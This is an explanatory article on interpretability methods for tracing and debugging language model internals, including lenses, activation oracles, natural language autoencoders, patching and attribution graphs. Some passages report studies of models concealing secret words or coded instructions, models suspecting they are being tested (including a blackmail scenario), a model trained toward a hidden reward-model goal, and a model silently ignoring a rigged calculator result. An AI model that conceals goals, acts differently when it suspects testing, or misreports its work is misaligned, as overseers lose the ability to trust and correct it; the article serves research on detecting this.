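| Parameter decomposition | the stored weights | a step the original matrix can perform | the same rule, as particular numbers in the matrix |

To find out what a model represented when it gave a bad answer, a developer can start with an SAE, which measures how strongly each feature is active on that input. The SAE does not locate the weights responsible. A VPD piece is part of the model's weights, so a developer can change it permanently, but the change affects every input on which the model uses that piece.

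The distinction is less sharp than the one between variables and code. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a newer form of parameter decomposition, describes each piece by what it reads, what it writes and when it takes part. It calculates the piece's contribution on a token as

e = g × (v · x)

and this number depends on the input as much as any activation does. To interpret the emoticon piece, the researchers likewise had to look at the texts on which the model needed it. The lists u and v are fixed numbers, but they have no more built-in meaning than the weights they came from.

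## Translating a model's internal state into words

SAE features and VPD pieces still need labels, but every language model contains a component that turns activations into words. At the end of the forward pass, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some tools apply this step to activations from the middle of the network, and others use a second language model trained to describe them. These tools are the closest equivalent to a debugger's list of variables, although some of the words they produce are wrong.

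### The logit lens

The simplest method applies the output step to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens, "logit" being the term for a raw score:

probabilities = softmax(W_U × norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the model's last normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training, and a hook can run it at every layer.

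Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, "spider" with the direction (1, 0) and "the" with (0, 1). If we ignore normalisation, an activation of (3, 0.5) gives scores of 3 and 0.5, which convert to probabilities of 92% and 8%, so a developer would read the activation as "spider".

The logit lens works only if the middle layer stores words in the same directions as the last layer. An early layer might store "spider" along (0, 1), and later layers might then move it to (1, 0). The activation (0.5, 3) would then represent a spider in the early layer, but the lens would give "the" a probability of 92%. Readouts from the early layers of real models are often nonsense, probably for this reason.

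Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a correction for each layer that makes its readout resemble the model's final prediction. They found this tuned lens more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. But a developer may want to see the intermediate steps instead. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it outputs "8". A correction that makes a middle layer read out as "8" matches the final prediction better than one that reveals "spider". According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the tuned lens tends to skip such steps.

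The logit lens has had mixed results with information that a model conceals. In one test, researchers trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In another, Llama-3.3-70B received a coded instruction and followed it without revealing it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier methods for reading the activations, which used the logit lens in both tests, recovered 4% of the secret words and 52% of the coded instructions.

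### LM-Debugger and KnowledgeDebugger

The output step can also translate stored weights. Multiplying a neuron's output weights, w_down, by W_U shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

LM-Debugger, which Mor Geva and colleagues presented in 2022, translates a model's internal state into words in a graphical interface. For each layer, it lists the ten highest-scoring tokens in the residual stream before and after the MLP block, along with the ten most active neurons and the tokens they promote. A developer can also search all the neurons for a word. To test whether a neuron affects the output, the developer can turn it off by setting its activation to zero, or on by setting it to the highest activation in that layer.

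*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) adds methods that edit facts in a model's weights. One example gives GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten predicted tokens at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42.

The researchers then edited layer 17 so that the model answered "Germany". In the edited model, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24, 15 layers earlier than the first sign of South Africa in the original model. Someone who checked only the answer would think the edit had worked. The readouts from this single example suggest that the model processes the new fact differently from one it learned in training.

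The tool also measures how well an edited model still predicts ordinary text. After an edit that placed China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose to 50 times its earlier value. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 3.9.

A word may appear in a readout because the model associates it with another word in the prompt, not because the model has recalled a fact. For a prompt about the Space Needle being located in downtown, "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3. When Benz and colleagues reworded the prompt so that "downtown" came early in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared in the early layers. They concluded that the model had probably just associated "downtown" with "Seattle".

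### Probes

The simplest probes, the small classifiers that Undercurrent runs during live use, have one weight for each coordinate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

With w = (1, −2), b = −1 and an activation of (3, 0.5), the sum in the exponent is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p is 0.73. Researchers train w and b on labelled examples until p is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 otherwise.

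A probe may find information that the model stores but does not use. Anthropic's researchers tested this with simple probes for intermediate steps that the model does not write out, such as "spider". They found the direction for "spider" by averaging the activations from many prompts that imply a spider, then subtracting the average for all the concepts in the test.

The researchers split each direction into two parts. The smaller part, about 10% to 15% of the direction by variance, made the model more likely to say particular words, and the larger part was the rest. They then replaced each part in turn with the corresponding part for another concept. Across 90 prompts, replacing the smaller part changed the model's answer to fit the new concept 61% of the time. Replacing the larger part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also kept the smaller part from changing. So most of what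 these probes detected had little effect on the answer.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers identified the small part with a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope is the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream changes with one coordinate of a middle layer's stream. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

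The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Because it includes later positions, it reflects what the model might say at some point, as well as the next token. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are specific to one of them. The output step then works as before:

probabilities = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

In the two-token example, J would swap the coordinates. The early activation (0.5, 3) would become (3, 0.5), and the lens would correctly show "spider".

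When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

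The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Those swaps took effect later than the spider swaps, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" as a separate step toward the answer.

A developer who knows the right intermediate values could use the lens much like a breakpoint. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If the model had answered incorrectly, the developer could have looked for the first wrong number. But the method may work less well for numbers. In another test, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials overall, and they worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

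Even a correct readout can mislead, because the model may not be using the word it shows for the current task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with several tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout each time. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
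| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contains a French sentence) | yes | yes |

A developer trying to find out why the model continued in Spanish would have found the right word, but changing it would have had no effect.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the readout showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to know the length of a line. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection".

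### Improved versions of the J-lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* attributes this to errors that build up as gradients are calculated back through many layers. The R-lens simplifies that calculation, for example by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant.

The R-lens also changes how credit is split between the two values that a gated neuron multiplies. If the neuron multiplies 3 by 2, using ordinary slopes credits each factor with the whole product of 6, for a total of 12. The R-lens splits the 6 evenly, so each factor gets 3.

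On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for such an intermediate step reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. This is some evidence that the early readouts show something the model uses. The R-lens did not improve readouts in the smallest models.

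The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, deals with another source of noise, token positions where the slopes are so erratic that they spoil the average. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the worst groups. It also uses the R-lens's changes and filters out meaningless tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it showed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version.

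Attempts to replicate the original work have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and judged the J-lens useful but limited. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at each of 11 layers. At the first, the J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th. That attempt used far fewer texts than Anthropic did, but raising the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, so the method may not suit a model as small as GPT-2.

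### Activation oracles

A lens produces a list of tokens but does not show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one idea or to three. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations using ordinary sentences.

An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the stream h at the placeholder:

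new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scales the activation v to the same length as the stream h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then v is scaled to (0, 5) and the new stream is (3, 9).

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, given only activations from the conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, which requires no human labels. Training took ten GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

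The researchers then gave oracles activations from the models with secrets. The oracles recovered 21% of the secret words and 59% of the coded instructions, compared with 4% and 52% for the logit-lens methods. But on one of three tests of this kind, the oracle did worse than methods that only prompt the model, for example with the unfinished sentence "The secret is".

Oracles usually give an answer even when they have little to go on, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change accuracy by about 10% in either direction. When they asked an oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable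 brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

If a developer asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes simply because the question makes that sound plausible. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, avoids this problem by describing activations without a question.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the reconstructor is included because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. A computer can, however, measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

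The researchers score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that always returns the mean activation scores 0.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and describe what a model would need to consider to predict the next token. They train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This training usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

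Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor continues to train at the same time, and the FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of its lines were odd.

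NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

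### Telling a description from a guess

A fluent description may contain ideas that the model under study never represented. Suppose a model reads a list of chess moves that includes a blunder. An oracle might recover the moves from the activations, identify the blunder itself, and report that the model had detected it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can use text inversion, the recovery of the original text from activations, to match a perfect oracle on many tests.

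Researchers can check these tools by giving the describing model the original text without the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing tests, activation descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the text. High scores on those tests are therefore not evidence that a tool reveals anything about the model's own processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests they use to track an NLA's progress.

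A stricter test is whether the oracle can identify information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only the words "My name is" and one of the names. The oracle had to identify facts such as the person's favourite food. Its accuracy was about 14% with the openly available models, compared with 5% for a copy of the model without oracle training. Its accuracy was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5.

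The sentence contained only a name, so the oracles must have obtained some of this information from the activations. Still, a developer who relied on the oracles would usually get a wrong answer. This may be partly because the models under study did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the people, although they answered open versions correctly more than 80% of the time.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an NLA's description is true. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that carries information about the activation in details that mean nothing to a human reader. In some early runs without the initial training on Claude's descriptions, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

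To check whether the later NLAs' descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved.

Editing a description and observing the model gives more direct evidence. The rabbit experiment leaves some doubt, because adding "mouse" to the activations might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". In a different experiment that avoided this problem, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting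 difference to the stream. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random direction. But the effect is fragile, and the researchers note that it does not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

Researchers can also change the model's situation and see whether the descriptions change with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to check whether NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of real tests, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned a test in its own output.

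When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven test sets to be more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every set. The percentages can be compared between conditions but mean little on their own. If each description had a 1% chance of mistakenly mentioning a test, about 39% of transcripts would have at least one such mention among their 50 descriptions. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model's own words expressed suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

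A developer checking a single description can look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to judge individual claims. The researchers could establish both patterns only for claims about the text, which they could check. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

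An important claim therefore needs support from a different kind of tool. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this by tracing which SAE features had influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

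## Tracing an output back through the network

To find out why Claude had reported 491, researchers worked backwards from the answer to the features that had influenced it. Programmers do something similar when a program crashes. Python, for example, prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the line where each one called the next. If a web browser crashed inside `remove_html_markup`, the trace might show that `load_page` called `clean_text` on line 40, and that `clean_text` called `remove_html_markup` on line 12. The function that produced the bad value may already have finished and so be missing from the trace, but the programmer has a short list of calls to start from.

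A programmer who halts Llama-3.1-8B in layer 16 can print a stack trace, but it lists the same functions for every prompt because the model runs all its layers in the same order whatever the text. The trace therefore doesn't show why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

Every layer also contributes directly to the output. At the end of the forward pass, the residual stream holds a token's initial numbers plus 64 additions, two from each of the 32 layers. If we hold the scaling in the last normalisation step fixed, the score for a possible next token is a sum as well:

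score = initial numbers + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention₃₂ + MLP₃₂

Each term is the amount one addition contributes to the score. A block can also act indirectly, by changing the input to later blocks. Information can pass through each of the 64 blocks or skip it, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible routes, about 18 billion billion, at a single token position.

The fifth assumption requires that a wrong value lead back to a local cause. Whether this holds in a network depends on how unevenly the influence is spread over these routes.

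### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a value mid-run, like the test that set `quote` back to false, but takes the new value from another run of the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. This is the good run.
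2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the bad run.
3. Repeat the bad run, but overwrite the activation of one component, such as an MLP block, with the value saved from the good run.
4. Do the same for every other component of interest.

The second run is bad only in that its answer isn't Paris. A developer investigating a mistake would pair a prompt the model gets wrong with a similar one it gets right.

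The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

recovery = (patched − bad) / (good − bad)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the good run, −1 in the bad run and 3 after patching. The recovery is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A component scores 0 if the patch changes nothing, and less than 0 if it pushes the answer further towards Rome.

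The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1. An activation saved from layer 20 already reflects whatever the earlier layers did in the good run, so several components that pass on the same piece of information can all score 0.8. Each score also takes a separate forward pass. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends starting with the whole residual stream at each layer before moving on to smaller parts such as attention heads and neurons. Faster methods estimate the scores from gradients.

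Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from the bad run into the good one to see what breaks the answer. The two directions can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The bad run uses random words instead. Restoring the head's activation in the bad run doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing, so patching the bad run finds only the neuron. Patching the good run finds both the head and the neuron, since the answer depends on both.

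Other circuits contain two components that can each supply the answer alone, and for these the search has to go the other way.

| Circuit | Copying good activations into the bad run | Copying bad activations into the good run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | neither A nor B restores the answer alone | A or B alone breaks the answer |
| Either A or B is enough | A or B alone restores the answer | neither A nor B breaks the answer alone |

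### What the comparison run decides

The prompt "The Colosseum is in" contains several kinds of information, including its language, the particular landmark and the need for a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that handle the language.

Patching won't reveal a component that does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country, because it gives a country in both runs.

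The results also depend on how researchers produce the bad run. They can swap the landmark for another, or add random noise to the numbers that represent its name. An influential earlier study used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. When they swapped landmarks instead, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and barely stood out.

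Zhang and Nanda saw the same problem in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which attention heads produce the answer, including three "name movers" that copy the name to the output. When results were scored by the probability of the right answer, patching with swapped names found one of the three name movers, and patching with noise found none. Noise did reveal a head of another type that swapping had missed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping. Even with swapping, a developer who picks a poor comparison can miss most of a known mechanism.

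### Attribution graphs

Patching scores components but doesn't show the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method from Anthropic that maps these connections for one prompt at a time. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are easier to label than neurons. It then fixes the attention weightings and normalisation at their values from the original model's run, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP blocks. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

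It also makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence = activation of the source × total weight from source to target

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a total weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Researchers can use these contributions to trace any active feature back to the features that contributed most to it, and from there to the words of the prompt, which produces an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explanation. People then group the remaining features by hand.

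*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both activate features that make the model say "Austin".

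The researchers tested this account on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". For this prompt, a developer could trace an answer back through readable steps, much as in an ordinary program.

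Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small part of what the model does. This is one team's rough judgement about one model, but the team had invented the method and had good reason to persist.

A graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model by different means. Without the corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. In a separate test, the replacement's response to a change drifted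 further from the original's with every layer.

The graphs also leave out how the model decides where to attend. Because the method fixes the attention weightings, a graph shows that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why. When the model had to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" hardly appeared in the graph. The researchers think its main role was to direct attention, which the graph doesn't show. If a model made a mistake because it attended to the wrong word, a developer could see the effects in the graph but not why the model attended to that word.

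Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for models whose weights are public, so other researchers can try the method on their own prompts.

### Circuits made of neurons

A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation to train. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B directly, without a transcoder, in work that the research organisation Transluce first presented in November 2025.

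They tested the method on grammar. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is", or choose between "like" and "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". The researchers estimated how much each neuron affects the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the most influential ones as the circuit, and set every other neuron to its average activation. They judged the circuit with two measures:

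faithfulness = (circuit only − no neurons) / (whole model − no neurons)

completeness = (all but the circuit − no neurons) / (whole model − no neurons)

Each entry is the gap between the verbs' scores, and "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the gap is 5 in the whole model and 1 with no neurons. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better.

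A circuit is sparser the fewer neurons it needs to score well. About 200 neurons were enough to score close to perfect on both measures. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it is used. Counted the same way, the whole model has about 2.3 million neurons on a five-token prompt, so the circuit is less than one ten-thousandth of the total. Attention kept working normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the complete mechanism.

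Circuits of SAE features needed to be about as large as circuits of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder units for building circuits, but they had chosen neurons by the size of their activations. Arora and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer. This is a fairer test because a neuron can be very active without affecting the model's choice between two verbs.

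They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-following version of the model. The program returned 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had found in a different model with a different method. Scaling the activations up or down in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a sensible way. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

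The researchers wrote 50 questions of this kind and, in most cases, could make the model name the state instead of the capital by changing only the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose description mentions state capitals. This neuron is as local a cause as a line of code. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and choosing 23 out of 257 by hand makes the mechanism look simpler than it is.

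### Several routes to the same answer

Even in the Dallas example, the graph contained direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas, as if the model had also memorised that the two go together. Lindsey and colleagues call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" started from his name, and another started from the word "sport" and made the model more likely to name any sport. Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which is further evidence of parallel mechanisms.

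When several routes through a network lead to an answer, which one is identified as the cause can depend on the test. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's replies during training. The training documents said that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

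In the attribution graph, the features for pleasing reward models contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more, apparently because training had tied chocolate to recipes in general. Yet suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "vegetables". A developer who ranked causes by the size of their contribution would therefore have put the cooking features ahead of the hidden goal, even though suppressing the goal's features fixed the answer.

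### Components that push back

Removing a component doesn't always reveal what it contributed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer during factual recall, another partly compensated by increasing its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.6, and a developer would underestimate the layer's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency across several models on ordinary text, but the process was noisy and the amount of compensation varied between attention heads.

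Backup parts are puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so it is unclear why training would prepare it for that. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no backup switches on. In each of four language models asked to judge whether statements were true or false, they found one or two core neurons that pushed strongly towards the right verdict, and later components, which they call counterweights, that pushed against it. Weakening the core neuron also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair.

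To test the idea, they varied the core neuron's signal gradually. They write the strength as λ, which is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the activation is halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the right verdict, they propose, follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. With own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the contribution is −1.5 in the normal run, 0.5 when λ is 0, and 2.5 when λ is −1. A researcher who compared only the normal run with an ablated one would see a harmful component turn helpful, although it responded to the core's signal in the same way in every run. A real backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

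Ahmad and colleagues drew each line from three settings of λ, and it predicted settings in between well, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 of them as counterweights. The researchers had selected components that write words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions don't describe whole models. They also found counterweights among the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between John and Mary. Their account of compensation is convincing for these two tasks, but they have not tested it on the wide range of text where earlier researchers saw compensation.

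Ablation can also make a component look too important. Setting an activation to zero may create a combination of numbers that later layers have never received, and their abnormal response becomes part of the measured effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that produce the song.

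### One parameter that ruins a model

The most extreme local cause is a single parameter. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that setting one parameter to zero can destroy a model's ability to write. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, the parameter is at row 3968, column 7003 of an early MLP block's output matrix. Apple, where the researchers worked, reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, did little harm.

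*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) shows the effect of removing a model's super weight on the prompt "my favorite condiment is". The intact model continues with mustard, while the model without its super weight produces a jumble of punctuation and foreign characters.

Later work explains why a single weight matters so much. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream, one of the two coordinates where Sun and colleagues described extreme activations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the large value to the first token in a text, which can attend only to itself. Later tokens average information from several tokens, which evens out their numbers. The first token therefore stands out, and neuron 7890 responds strongly to it and hardly at all to the others. The neuron's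 weights send this response into a few coordinates such as 2533, and from the next layer on, attention goes largely to the first token.

Researchers call that token an attention sink. To test the start of this chain, Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. That token also became an attention sink. According to Wesel, the original study had considered super weights unrelated to attention sinks, but in the model Wesel examined, removing the super weights also reduced attention to the first token.

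The finding holds for some models but not all. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the parameters that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, one to six in each, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-1B rose from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing the two largest weights in five other models had no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in activations, not for large weights. Wesel used spikes to find super weights in four mixture-of-experts models, but zeroing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherently. Its super weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as essential.

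Removing a super weight breaks the whole model, but super weights explain very little about any particular answer. If a model suddenly produced nonsense after someone had copied or compressed its weights, an engineer could usefully check these few parameters. Checking them would not explain why a model named the wrong capital for one state, because the model needs them for every other answer as well.

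### How local the causes are

Some behaviour depends heavily on one or two neurons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its value for the opposite statement. For a true and a false statement together, the right verdicts' lead over the wrong ones fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so that neuron accounted for 53% of the lead. In the other three models, two neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. The right verdict still led on average after the change, so a large part of the cause lay elsewhere in the network.

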